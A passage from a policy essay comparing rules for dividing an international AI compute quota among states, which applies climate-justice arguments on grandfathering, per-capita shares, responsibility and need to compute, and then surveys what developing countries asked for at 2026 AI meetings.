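"Everyone else" includes states with very different interests. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the European Union's share of the world's compute at 5%. This figure is rough, because the memo counts only about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in the United States, China and the rest of the G7 combined, less than a tenth of Stanford HAI's world total. Nobody publishes a comparable share for India or Africa. If the EU has 5 of the 18 units, India, Africa and all the remaining states share the other 13.

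| | Grandfathering | Blend, *w* = 0.5 | Shares by GDP | Equal per-capita shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 5 | 5 | 18 | 5 |
| India | part of 13 | at least 9 | 4 | 18 |
| Africa | part of 13 | at least 9.5 | 3 | 19 |
| All other states | part of 13 | at least 18.5 | 32 | 37 |

India and Africa gain most from any rule that gives weight to population. Under equal per-capita shares, India would have 18 units, nearly twice what China has now. Africa would have 19 units, divided among 54 states. Nigeria, the most populous, would get about 3, or half a million H100-equivalents, six times the capacity of Horinger. Many of the others would get a small fraction of one unit.

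The EU would get about 5 units under three of the four rules, because its share of compute roughly matches its share of population. Under the GDP rule it would get many more, and more than China. India and Africa would have good reason to oppose the GDP rule, since India would get less than a quarter of what it would get by population, and Africa less than a sixth.

### A total that can rise

A carbon budget shrinks as countries use it, because each tonne emitted leaves less for later. Chips are different. A chip that runs today can run again tomorrow, so a quota of 100 units is still 100 units next year, and governments could agree to raise it. If they raised the world total from 100 units to 400, each rule would divide it like this:

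| Rule | United States | China | Everyone else | Growth in the total at which the US keeps its 72 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | 288 | 40 | 72 | none needed |
| Blend, *w* = 0.5 | 152 | 54 | 194 | 1.9 times |
| Shares by GDP | 104 | 68 | 228 | 2.8 times |
| Equal per-capita shares | 16 | 68 | 316 | 18 times |

Under the blend, the United States' share would fall from 72% to 38%, but its holdings would more than double, from 72 units to 152, so no American company would have to switch off any chips. Equal per-capita shares would still cut American holdings from 72 units to 16.

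Luke Emberson of Epoch AI finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. His colleague Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the total grew at the slower of these rates, it would quadruple in about eighteen months. The United States would be back to 72 units under the blend in about eight months.

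An agreement to limit compute would presumably slow this down. If the total grew by 25% a year, the United States would take just under three years to get back to 72 units under the blend and about thirteen under equal per-capita shares. If governments froze the total at 100, the problem would be much more like the one with carbon, because American owners would have to scrap, sell or move 34 of their 72 units under the blend.

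Growth also changes how contraction and convergence works, since the total no longer contracts. Suppose the total grows by 25% a year while shares move in a straight line to equal per-capita levels over ten years. The American allowance rises from 72 units to 119 in the sixth year, even though its share has fallen to 31%. It then falls to about 81 units in the ninth year and 37 in the tenth, so owners would have to retire more than half their chips in the final year. Negotiators could avoid this by cutting the American share by the same percentage every year. The allowance would then shrink by about 6% a year from the start, and owners could probably comply by not replacing some of their worn-out chips.

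Whether the United States loses when the total rises depends on what it wants compute for. A hospital or a software company cares how much computing it can buy, so 152 units are better than 72. A defence ministry may care more about how much the country has relative to a rival, which doesn't change with the total. On the customs data, the United States has 7.2 times as much compute as China. The blend would reduce that ratio to 2.8, and the GDP rule to 1.5. Under equal per-capita shares, China would have more than four times as much as the United States.

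*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026, Forethought) makes a strong case that the ratio of US to Chinese compute matters. Parrack argues that the United States can accept a slowdown in its most advanced AI work because its real advantage over China is about nine times as much compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. With more compute, a country can run more AI researchers and experiments in parallel, and put more AI workers into the economy and, if needed, the military. Parrack expects this advantage to grow as AI improves. If Parrack is right, a quota with a large weight on population would remove the advantage that makes a slowdown acceptable for the United States.

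Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States could not. Pooling would matter more under the blend than it does now. If five American companies split the current 72 units evenly, each has 14.4, more than all of China's 10. If they split the 38 units they would have under the blend, each has 7.6, while a pooled Chinese effort has 13.5.

### Choosing the base year and the method of counting

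Equal per-capita shares can be calculated from a census alone, but grandfathering, which makes up half of the blend, requires an agreed record of how much compute each state held on a base date. The next table applies the blend to four different records, using today's population shares each time. The last row uses a forecast from Europe 2031 that China will have about 15% of the world's compute in 2031, Europe about 5% and the rest of the world outside the United States about 11%, which leaves about 69% for the United States.

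| What the base record counts | US share | China's share | US units under the blend | China's units under the blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters by location, May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 39.5 | 16 |
| Compute acquired since 2022, by destination | 72% | 10% | 38 | 13.5 |
| Chips by owner, end of 2025 | at least 71% | 5% | at least 37.5 | 11 |
| Forecast for 2031 | 69% | 15% | 36.5 | 16 |

With *w* at 0.5, any difference in the base share changes the quota by half as much. The American quota varies by 3 units, or about 8%. China's varies by 5 units, and its highest figure is almost 50% above its lowest, so China has more reason than the United States to argue about data.

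The unit of measurement could affect a state's grandfathered share as much as the base year does. Europe 2031 calculates from Epoch AI's ownership data that China has about 11% of the world's AI compute measured in gigawatts, roughly double its share in H100-equivalents. China's grandfathered share would therefore be about twice as large if the base record were in gigawatts.

The base date matters most to a state whose building has recently sped up or stopped. Suppose a state holds 10 of the world's 100 units of compute and builds nothing for a year while the world total grows 3.3-fold to 330. Setting the base date a year earlier would then more than triple its grandfathered share. A later base date currently favours the United States, which acquired 78% of the new compute in the first half of 2026, as 何 reports. If that continued, its share of the whole stock would rise gradually from 72%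 towards 78% as older chips came to matter less. Europe 2031's forecast assumes that the trend will reverse.

**Ownership.** Counting compute by owner rather than location would hardly change the American minimum, but host countries in Europe, Asia and the Gulf would lose American-owned data centres from their base. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves a significant minority of chips in an "Other" category and does not estimate where each company's chips are. It also assigns ownership informally, which is good enough for research. Treaty negotiators would need a legal definition, because some data centres belong partly to their developers or to outside investors, as Meta's planned Hyperion site will.

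Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips to the ownership data would raise China's share from about 5% to about 9%, and its quota under the blend from 11 units to 13. The blend would therefore give China a reason to declare the smuggled chips it held on the base date and to hide any that arrived later. Under equal per-capita shares, it would have a reason to hide all of them.

Counting by use would raise China's share further. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that China has remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s through foreign clouds in 2026 and will have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Based on Stanford HAI's estimate of the world total, 1 million H100s is about 6 units. The true figure is likely to be lower, because the world's stock has probably grown a good deal since that estimate. Each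 unit added to China's share would be subtracted from the share of whichever state the other methods credit with the chips.

Governments might divide only the compute that trains the most advanced systems, on the grounds that those training runs are the most dangerous. A chart by Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable AI models, shows the United States and China accounting for nearly all of the estimated training compute. Grandfathering would then give everyone else almost nothing. The blend would give everyone else about 40 units, all from the population half of the formula, compared with 48.5 if the quota covered all compute. Equal per-capita shares would stay at 4 for the United States, 17 for China and 79 for everyone else, since they don't depend on how much compute each state already has.

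The base year would be even more contentious for a training quota. Poleg's chart adds up training compute by the year developers published their models and splits multinational models equally between the countries involved. A few very large runs can dominate a year's total. A state whose only large model came out in December could have a useful share in one base year and nothing in the next.

A small share of training compute may also be of little use on its own. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the cost of running AI systems rises with the number of users in a country, whereas the cost of training is the same however many people use the result. They project that the hardware and other costs of a leading training run will grow from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. A state whose quota covered a tenth of such a run would have to pool its quota with others or settle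 for a less capable system. Epoch AI also estimates that most of the world's compute probably does not go to the leading AI developers, so a training quota would leave most of it undivided.

### The incentive to build before the base date

If governments announce a future base date, every chip a state acquires before then can increase its quota. Suppose they announce in January that they will measure holdings in December and use the blend to divide a fixed total of 400 units. A small state holds 1 of the world's 100 units and builds one more, which raises its base share from 1% to almost 2%. Half of that increase counts in the blend, so building one unit raises the state's quota by about 2 units.

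For a small amount of extra building, the gain for each unit is

extra quota = (1 − *w*) × (1 − *f/F*) × *Q/F*

where *f* is what the state holds, *F* is the world's stock on the base date and *Q* is the total that governments will divide. The small state gains about 2 units for each unit it builds, while the United States gains only 0.56. The United States already has 72% of the stock, so when it builds more it mostly raises the world total against which negotiators measure its own holdings.

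This restraint on the largest holder disappears if governments define the new total as four times the compute that exists in December. The United States, too, then gains about 2 units for each one it builds, because its building enlarges the total. Fixing *Q* as a number in advance would be safer, even if negotiators found it harder to agree on.

If every state doubled its holdings before December, their shares and their quotas from the fixed total would stay the same. But the world would have 200 units of compute instead of 100, even though the agreement is meant to limit compute. A state that held back while others built would lose quota, so each would have a reason to keep building even if all would prefer to stop.

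Small states gain most per chip, but states that can build quickly are best placed to exploit a deadline. In Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's model of data-centre competitiveness, the United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest, largely because major projects move fastest there. Projects take longest in Germany. India ranks fifth, and would rise to second if it could build a year faster. A deadline twelve months away would therefore favour states with fast permits and grid connections at least as much as states with greater need. China is held back by a shortage of chips.

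Companies already have commercial reasons to build quickly. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million, or over 5% of its value, according to the same model. America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. A base date would give governments a reason to speed up this spending further, perhaps with subsidies or by waiving planning rules. Europe would want a later date. Abecassis and colleagues expect five EU "gigafactories" to deliver more than 100,000 specialised AI chips each by 2027, and a base date at the end of 2026 would probably exclude most of this capacity.

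A state might also raise its base share without building a working data centre. Epoch AI mostly counts chips when the seller records the revenue, which can be weeks or months before anyone installs them. If negotiators did the same, a state could raise its share by stockpiling chips it had no electricity to run. If they counted only chips in operation, a state waiting for a grid connection would get a smaller share. The world's stock grows 3.3-fold a year, or about a third every three months, so even a short lag could noticeably change the shares. Under an ownership rule, a state could gain quota if one of its companies bought a foreign competitor.

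The simplest remedy is a base date in the past. In 1997, the Kyoto negotiators measured cuts from 1990 levels. Chips built after the base date wouldn't count toward a state's quota, but states might still build them if they expected a later round of talks to reset the date. Records of past compute would also be poor, and China could reasonably object to a quota based on figures that the Federal Reserve treats as lower bounds.

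Averaging each state's yearly shares over several years would weaken the incentive. If negotiators added up the quantities instead, the last year would count far more than the others. With a stock growing 2.5 times a year, it would make up 64% of a three-year sum. A larger weight on population reduces the incentive more reliably. At *w* = 0.8, the small state that builds one extra unit gains 0.8 units of quota, and at *w* = 1 it gains nothing.

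## Which fairness arguments carry over from emissions to compute?

Philosophers have argued for decades about who has a fair claim to emit greenhouse gases. Applying their arguments to compute means deciding what corresponds to an emission. The danger from running AI chips corresponds to the carbon dioxide, even though a quota would count the chips themselves. A chip is more like a power station, because somebody paid to build it, it does useful work, and running it can endanger other people. Governments that capped compute would be judging how much risk from advanced AI the world can accept, just as setting a carbon budget requires judging how much warming the world can accept.

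Compute is only loosely analogous to emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, while the risk from a chip depends on what its owner does with it and on who else has chips. An essay in the Mary Robinson Foundation's *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (2015) describes emissions as zero-sum, but shares of compute are zero-sum only while the total stays fixed, and governments could raise the total if developers learned to build AI more safely.

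### Past use and investment

Few philosophers have defended grandfathering. *The Intrinsic Justifiability of Grandfathering in Climate Politics* (Kamminga, 2020) quotes two objections that the political theorist Simon Caney made in 2009: grandfathering would give poor countries so few emission rights per person that they would stay poor, and it would reward the countries that caused the problem. Both objections have counterparts for compute. Based on the customs data, grandfathering would leave 18 of 100 units for all countries other than the United States and China, and the largest share would go to the state whose companies had done most to make a limit necessary.

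The best-known defence, *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (Bovens, 2011), starts from John Locke's seventeenth-century account of how people can come to own unowned land. A settler may fence off a plot if the settler can use the whole plot and enough land of the same quality remains for others. Some settlers take large plots and some take none, which is fair because nobody ends up worse off. When further fencing would start to harm others, the community stops it, and existing owners keep what they have. Bovens argues that industrial countries took up the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases in much the same way. In his view, their early emissions harmed nobody, so they acquired a claim to go on emitting that should carry some weight when governments divide the remaining capacity.

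Countries have such a claim only for emissions made before further emissions became harmful, and Bovens admits to not knowing when that was. Countries discovered the problem late and kept increasing their emissions. With compute, governments could in principle cap the total just before it became too dangerous, and then every existing chip would count towards a claim. If they concluded that the world already had too much compute, the most recent purchases would not count, and most purchases are recent.

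Locke's condition about leaving enough for others is harder for the leading state to meet. Chip factories take years to expand, so a company that buys a large part of their output leaves less for other buyers. The US government has also barred Chinese companies from buying the best American-designed chips. A settler who fenced a field and then kept the neighbours off the remaining land would have a weak claim against them. Washington may have had security reasons for the ban, but Locke's argument depends on the others being no worse off.

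Bovens also argues that a claim that was sound at the start need not last forever. In his example, if a lake becomes crowded and the authorities stop issuing boat licences, latecomers lose little, because they can buy a licence from someone else or take up another hobby. But a country that could not get emission rights when industry ran on fossil fuels would stay poor. Bovens therefore accepts grandfathering only as a starting point, from which shares should gradually become more equal.

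The American philosopher Robert Nozick described a related case in which several people own wells in a desert and all but one run dry. Nozick thought the owner of the working well was not entitled to charge whatever the others would pay, unless the well had survived through the owner's good management. Bovens adds that the owner's good management is a weak justification for heirs to charge such prices.

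A state without chips is like the person without a boat if its hospitals and businesses can rent American AI systems at ordinary prices, because a small quota then does it little harm. It is more like the person without water if American companies can refuse to serve it or charge what they like, as the owner of the last well could. The Lockean case for a large American quota is therefore much better if the United States guarantees foreign access.

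**Expectations.** People also plan their lives around what they already do. Many people in rich countries expect to go on emitting far more than a just per-capita share. Meyer and Sanklecha argue in *Individual Expectations and Climate Justice* (2011) that holding this expectation is reasonable given what people know, but morally permissible only with major qualifications.

Owners of AI chips, like owners of power stations, expect to keep using what they bought, but for a shorter period. A coal-fired power station can run for forty years, while companies usually expect to replace AI chips after about five or six. Respecting this expectation would mean letting owners use their chips until they wear out, or paying them to stop earlier, but it would not require giving the state where they live a permanent share of compute. Most owners also bought their chips after a public warning about AI.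 In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the world's compute has grown more than tenfold since then.

The defence of grandfathering based on bad luck is weaker for compute than for emissions. Rudolf Schuessler's *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering* (2017) rejects Bovens's Lockean argument. As Kamminga reports, Schuessler instead argues that rich countries deserve time to adjust because their economies already depended on fossil fuels when they learned about global warming around 1990. By contrast, a company that ordered a data centre in 2026 knew that governments might restrict it.

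**The difficulty of cutting back.** A modest version of grandfathering carries over best. In *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, Knight (2013) argues that past emissions are one reason among several for giving someone more emission rights, because people who depend on emissions find it harder to reach a given lower level. Suppose two equally rich people, High and Low, emit 10 and 5 tonnes and must reduce their combined emissions to 10 tonnes. An equal split would require High to cut 5 tonnes and Low to cut nothing. Knight suggests allowing High about 6 tonnes and Low about 4, so that both cut back.

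Knight then adds a third person, Poor, who benefits more from each tonne than either of the others. If High and Poor had to divide 10 tonnes, the right split might be 4 for High and 6 for Poor. If Low and Poor had to divide them, it might be 3 for Low and 7 for Poor. High's past emissions are worth an extra tonne, but High still gets less than Poor. This answers Caney's objections fairly well, since giving some weight to past use need not leave rich emitters with the largest share.

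The argument applies to compute only if someone has to cut back. If the world total doubled, the United States would lose no chips under the blend, so it could not claim hardship from cutting back. If the total were frozen, it would have to give up 34 units, including some chips running services that people rely on, many of them in other countries. A German hospital that depends on a data centre in Virginia has the kind of claim Knight describes, but a quota based on territory would credit that claim to the United States.

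Knight also considers whether people chose their costly habits. Someone who deliberately develops a taste for vintage claret has little claim to extra money for it, but someone who grew up in a town without buses can hardly be blamed for needing a car. By this reasoning, a patient whose clinic has adopted an AI system has a stronger claim to compute than a company racing to build a bigger system, because the patient had less choice.

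**Having paid for the chips.** Power companies bought their power stations just as other companies bought their chips, and Bovens already counts such investments in favour of industrial countries. This weakens the argument, which an American negotiator might make, that compute differs from emissions because companies bought their chips while nobody bought the atmosphere. Owning a chip also doesn't settle how much computing its owner may do, any more than owning a car settles how fast its owner may drive. If governments force companies to switch off chips they bought lawfully, the companies have a reasonable claim to compensation, but once they are compensated, the purchase gives their state no further claim. At an assumed $25,000 per H100-equivalent, buying out the 34 units would cost about $145 billion, less than a quarter of what America's biggest technology companies are spending on computing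 clusters in 2026.

Kamminga argues more boldly that creating a resource gives a people a right to use it. Oil was of little use until inventors in Europe and America learned to drill for it and burn it in engines, so Kamminga rejects the idea that fossil fuels and the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions were common property from the beginning. Kamminga concludes that Western countries are entitled to a larger share, but would balance this against a duty to avoid harm and the ability to pay.

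This argument suits compute better than oil, because people make chips, whereas oil is a natural resource. But it favors those who created the technology, who are often not those who now hold the chips. The United States would have a strong claim because American companies designed most of them. Taiwan, whose factories make and package nearly all of the advanced ones, would deserve much more than it now holds, and the United Arab Emirates, which mainly buys them, would deserve very little. People in many countries wrote the text from which AI systems learned, so they would have some claim too. And inventing a machine doesn't entitle anyone to endanger others with it, so the duty to avoid harm in Kamminga's own account would limit the claim in the very cases a quota covers.

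### Equal shares of something nobody made

Agarwal and Narain argued for equal per-capita shares of the oceans, forests and air that absorb carbon dioxide. Nobody made these natural sinks, but companies made the world's chips, so India cannot claim 18% of the chips just because it has 18% of the world's people. Someone defending equal shares of compute would have to identify something other than the chips to be shared equally.

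The best candidate for a shared resource comparable to the atmosphere is the limited amount of risk that the world can accept. If only so much dangerous computing is tolerable, any state that does some of it leaves less for the others. Nobody made or owns this allowance, and everyone faces the danger, including people in countries with no AI chips. On this view, chip owners may rightfully own their chips but have no special right to impose risk on others, just as the owner of a riverside factory has no special right to fill the river with waste.

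This is a good reply to the view that buying chips settles the matter, but it does not show that each state should get compute in proportion to its population. Caney, who favours global equality in general, explains why for emissions in *Just Emissions* (2012). Egalitarians want people to have equal shares of goods overall, so a person with fewer emission rights could have more of something else. Caney is responding to the political theorist Steve Vanderheiden, who argued that everyone is entitled to an equal part of the atmosphere because it lies outside every state's territory. But deep-seabed minerals, fish in the open ocean and satellite orbits also lie outside every state's territory. Even if these and the atmosphere belong to everyone equally, people should have equal shares of their combined value, not necessarily of each one.

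Caney also points out that people want energy, food and transport rather than emissions. Suppose one person may emit 1 tonne and another only 0.75, but the second has more efficient equipment and gets just as much energy. It would be odd to call the second person worse off. Similarly, newer chips do much more agent work per H100-equivalent than older ones, so two states with equal quotas could get very different amounts of useful AI, and a state with a smaller quota but better software could get more than one with a larger quota.

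If the allowance belongs to everyone, states could share its value in money. Suppose governments divided a quota of 17.1 million H100-equivalents by population and let states sell what they did not use for $1,000 per H100-equivalent per year. The whole quota would be worth about $17 billion a year, or $2 for each person on Earth. The United States would need to buy 68% of the quota to keep its present 72% share, which would cost about $11.6 billion a year. India would receive 18% of the quota and earn $2.9 billion a year if it kept 1% and sold the rest. The price could be far higher under a strict cap, but equal ownership of the allowance is compatible with very unequal use of chips.

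A defender of equal quotas could answer that some goods should never be for sale, an argument Caney also considers, drawing on the economist James Tobin. Few people would think it fair to give one citizen fewer votes and compensate them with cash, because equal votes express equal standing. Caney sees no reason to treat emissions like votes and groups them with restaurant meals and holidays. Compute is harder to classify, because selling a quota looks a little more like selling a vote if control of most of the world's compute lets one government decide matters for everyone else.

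Still, the argument from equal standing would support an equal say in decisions about AI more directly than equal numbers of chips. A national quota belongs to a government, and an Indian farmer gains no say in those decisions when the government in Delhi acquires a data centre. Tobin worried that parents might spend their children's food money on something else. A government that received quota on behalf of 200 million poor people could likewise rent all of it to a foreign company and keep the money. The argument is better suited to deciding who sets the world total and who approves dangerous training runs.

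### Responsibility for creating the danger

Henry Shue's *Global environment and international inequality* (1999) defends the rule that those who make a mess should clean it up. Rich countries grew richer by burning fossil fuels, while the damage fell on everyone. Those who suffered it may therefore ask rich countries to bear larger burdens in future, at least until those burdens make up for the unfair advantage.

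Compute has no close equivalent to the stock of carbon dioxide in the air. When a training run ends, the chips are free for other work, and the computation itself leaves nothing behind that keeps harming people. The knowledge developers gained and the systems they released do last, but they are hard to capture in a formula like the one Brazil proposed in 1997. A company that publishes a powerful model for anyone to download may add more to the danger than one that used ten times as much compute and kept its model private. Most of the harm that worries supporters of a limit also lies in the future, so there is little past damage to assign responsibility for. CBDR fits AI's electricity use more easily, and *Common but Different Futures* (Ray 2022) proposes reviving it for AI's carbon footprint.

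Leading states may still owe something for making a limit necessary. Suppose a country holds 1 unit of compute and had planned to build 5, then hears that the world cannot safely have more because American and Chinese companies have raced to build systems that nobody knows how to control. The country would be giving up computing that its hospitals and businesses would have used, to deal with a danger it did little to create. Shue compares this sort of arrangement to telling someone, "I broke it, but I want you to clean it up," which makes one side the other's servant.

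Shue answers three objections on behalf of poor countries, and they come out differently for AI:

| Objection | Shue's reply for emissions | How the reply fares for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Poor countries benefited too | They mostly had to pay for what they received | Weaker, since many people use AI systems free of charge |
| Nobody knew of the harm | Responsibility for damage doesn't require blame, though punishment does | Hardly needed, since developers discussed the danger openly |
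| Earlier generations did it | People in rich countries still benefit from what those generations built | Not needed, since the same companies are still building |

The case for holding someone responsible is clearer for AI than for nineteenth-century coal, but how much they owe is much less clear. Leading states could argue that somebody would have built these systems anyway, and that AI may bring benefits large enough to outweigh the risk. Lagging states can ask for help without refuting either argument, by pointing out that the leaders have kept most of the profits while spreading the risk to everyone.

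A smaller American quota is only one way to settle such a debt, and it may not help the countries that are owed much, because a country without reliable electricity can do little with extra quota. The leading states could instead fund inspections, share AI safety research, or supply computing to states that give up the chance to build their own. Caney (2005) argues in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* that the polluter-pays principle has considerable appeal but cannot determine on its own who should bear the burdens of climate change. The same is true of compute, especially for burdens that nobody clearly caused.

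For those costs, Shue would look to ability to pay. Suppose three parties have incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900, and the poorest needs $750 to survive. If each pays a third of its income, the richest gives ten times as much as the poorest and still has $6,000, but the poorest has only $600, which is too little to survive. This reasoning does not depend on carbon. If an agreement on compute requires inspectors and monitoring equipment, a rich state should pay a larger share of the cost than a poor one, regardless of which state built the dangerous systems.

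### Useful services and more capable systems

Shue's *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993) separates emissions that people need for a minimally decent life from those they could do without. Shue wanted to stop climate policy from making poor people give up cooking fuel so that rich people could keep their big cars. According to *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition* (2019), Shue was particularly worried that a market in emission permits would price poor people out of energy when fossil fuels were all they could afford.

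The closest parallel in compute to the distinction between subsistence and luxury emissions is between running useful AI systems and training more capable ones. A clinic that uses AI to read X-rays needs a small amount of computing every day. A company that trains a system to beat its competitors wants an enormous amount, often for a purpose that isn't a basic need. In one respect the distinction matters more for compute than for carbon, because a frontier training run may be much more dangerous than the clinic's work, while a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whether it comes from a yacht or a kitchen stove. A rule that gave priority to basic services could therefore both protect the poor and reduce risk.

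Running AI systems can be harmful, though. A state could run a million copies of a system to do military planning or design a more capable successor, without any large training run. Training can also meet a need, such as when researchers adapt a system to a language that few developers support. And since most AI chips can do both kinds of work, an inspector cannot tell by looking at them whether they serve a clinic or an arms laboratory. Negotiators would have to examine what the chips were doing, which is harder than counting them.

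The argument that each state should get enough to meet its people's needs is weaker for compute than for emissions. The Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, observes that even food is not always a necessity, since people go on eating when they are full. Nearly everyone alive has spent most of their life without modern AI, so a state can hardly claim that access to a chatbot is as urgent as heating in winter. The case for need becomes stronger as schools, courts and hospitals elsewhere come to depend on AI and a country without it falls behind. But governments would have to revise any list of essential uses every few years.

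A guaranteed minimum of compute might use only a small part of the world's total. The world has one H100-equivalent for every 480 people. If basic services required one for every 2,000 people, a figure chosen only for illustration, serving everyone would take 24% of the total. Africa would need between 4% and 5%, compared with 19% under an equal per-capita split. The remaining 76% would still need an allocation rule. Better chips would reduce the share needed for basic services, and heavier use would increase it.

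This guarantee would be for a service, which could run on chips in another country. Caney's point about emissions applies again, since what matters is whether people get the benefit. AI services cross borders much more easily than most benefits of fossil fuels. A doctor in Kenya can get an answer from an American data centre in a few seconds. Need is therefore a good argument for access but a weaker one for national quotas.

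A foreign supplier can, however, cut off the AI service. Caney accepts that a substitute may be imperfect when geopolitics makes its supply unreliable, and thinks compensation can sometimes make up the difference. The leading state could agree to pay a penalty if it interrupted the service, or let several countries supply it so that no single country could stop it. If it would agree to neither, a lagging state would have a much stronger argument for having its own chips.

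### Adding actors and concentrating power

Climate negotiators can ignore where a permitted tonne of carbon dioxide is emitted. If Germany transfers emission rights to Ghana and Ghana uses them, the effect on the climate is the same as if Germany had used them. Moving AI chips between states, however, can make the world more or less dangerous, even if the total number of chips stays the same.

One worry is that more states would be able to build a dangerous system. Suppose each state with enough compute has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster that year is then about 2% with two such states and nearly 10% with ten. The risks would not really be independent, since states copy one another's methods and respond to one another's projects, but most reasons for wanting few nuclear powers also apply to compute.

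Equal per-capita shares would not necessarily increase the number of states that could do it. A great deal depends on how much compute a dangerous system takes. The next table assumes that a state could devote its whole quota to one project, and counts the European Union as a single state:

| Compute needed for a dangerous system | Able to build it under grandfathering | Able to build it under equal per-capita shares |
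|---|---|---|
| 20 units | United States | nobody |
| 12 units | United States | India, China |
| 2.5 units | United States, China, the EU and at most five others | India, China, the EU, United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil |

If a dangerous system needs a very large share of the world's compute, dividing the total more equally could leave every state with too little to build one, unless states pooled their quotas. If it needs only a small share, many states could build one under either rule, and a training threshold would be more useful than the choice between them. Better algorithms will probably reduce the compute needed over time, which would make the lower rows of the table more relevant.

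Concentrated compute poses a danger that concentrated emissions do not. A state with 72% of the world's compute could use it to gain a lasting military or economic advantage over everyone else, and the people most at risk would have no vote there. A country that produced 72% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions would do great harm, but its emissions would not give it power over other countries.

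Someone who mainly fears accidents or terrorism may prefer that two or three careful states hold nearly all the compute, while someone who mainly fears domination may prefer many holders, even if that means some more accidents. Neither concern supports grandfathering as such, because the states that hold the chips now may not be the most careful, and neither supports shares that match population. A small number of holders under outside inspection might partly satisfy both concerns. This arrangement would also give the states without compute a strong claim to a place among the inspectors.

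### Judging an agreement by mutual gain

Some lawyers think all these arguments are irrelevant. In *International Paretianism*, Posner and Weisbach (2013) argue that a climate treaty should leave no member worse off than it would be without one. States join treaties because they expect to gain, and no world government can force them to join. Posner and Weisbach therefore want negotiators to stop trying to right past wrongs or redistribute wealth through a climate treaty. They note that their principle rules out nearly all the major proposals.

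Requiring that every state gain would exclude many allocation rules for compute too. A frozen total with equal per-capita shares would take 68 of the United States' 72 units, and the United States would sign only if it thought the danger it avoided was worth more than the chips. But there are usually many possible agreements from which every state would gain. Suppose that without an agreement, a leading state can expect a future worth 60 and a lagging state one worth 10, and that an agreement would raise the total from 70 to 100. Both gain whether the leading state gets 61 and the lagging state 39, or the leading state gets 89 and the lagging state 11. Bargaining power will decide between these outcomes unless an argument about fairness does.

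Critics usually object that a principle rewards the strong if it measures each state's gains against what it would have had without an agreement. Suppose a lagging state's future would have been worth 20 if the leading state had not been racing to build dangerous systems. The race reduces that to 10, so the lagging state will now accept a worse deal, and the leading state benefits from the threat it created. For climate change, a strict version of the principle could require poor, hot countries to pay rich, cool ones to cut emissions, since the poor countries have more to lose from warming.

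The risks from AI may be less lopsided than those from emissions. If developers lost control of a very capable system, Americans would have as much to fear as Ghanaians, so the United States would gain from a limit even without being paid to accept it. This applies only to dangers that leading states share. If the danger is that the leading state will dominate the others, that state may expect to gain from going ahead, and a strict rule of mutual gain would require its potential victims to pay it to stop. Posner and Weisbach could reply that paying is still better than being dominated. That may correctly predict how the states would bargain, but it gives the victims no reason to think the price is fair.

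Leaving fairness out may not make agreement easier. Caney notes that China and other large developing countries refused to discuss emissions separately from poverty and development. The agreements to protect the ozone layer, by contrast, combined limits on harmful chemicals with money and substitute technology for developing countries. They also included the threat of trade restrictions against countries that stayed out. These terms gave developing countries reason to consider the agreements reasonable and producers of the chemicals reason to sign.

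## What do developing countries and middle powers ask for?

In 2026, developing countries set out what they want from AI at three large meetings: a summit in New Delhi in February, the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in early July, and the World AI Conference in Shanghai later that month. Governments, UN officials and campaign groups asked for computing, money, training and more influence over the rules. The published statements and summaries record no request for a national compute quota. A government may have asked for one elsewhere, but quotas have not become a common demand.

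One likely reason is that no agreed world total exists, so countries have nothing to claim a share of. Another is that a quota is a ceiling as well as an entitlement. If India had a quota of 3 million H100-equivalents, it would still have to find the money and electricity for them, and it would have promised not to install more. At present, it may install as many as it can afford and other countries will sell it.

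### Chips and the freedom to build

China made the most direct demand about chips, that the United States stop restricting them. In his Shanghai speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, President Xi (2026) urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) calls this a longstanding Chinese complaint. A government that wants chip restrictions removed has little reason to propose a compute quota, unless the quota came with a right to buy the best American chips.

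Some people from poorer countries oppose early limits of any kind. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) quotes Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, telling the conference that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning". Enkhbayar argued that countries first had to be able to take part in the AI economy. A former president does not speak for a government, and the conference's host was making a similar argument.

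The South Centre, an intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries, lists seven priorities in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). One is that AI rules should leave each country "policy space" to try its own approach. A supply of chips is not among the seven, and compute appears only in a list of gaps to close that also includes energy, connectivity, finance and skills.

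### Public computing facilities

India's government AI mission aims to provide more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI, as public infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026), a record of a session at the New Delhi summit. Even if every GPU were as powerful as an H100, this would be about 0.2% of the world's compute. If quotas were equal per person, India's would be about eighty times as large. Private companies in India also hold chips, but nobody publishes a national total.

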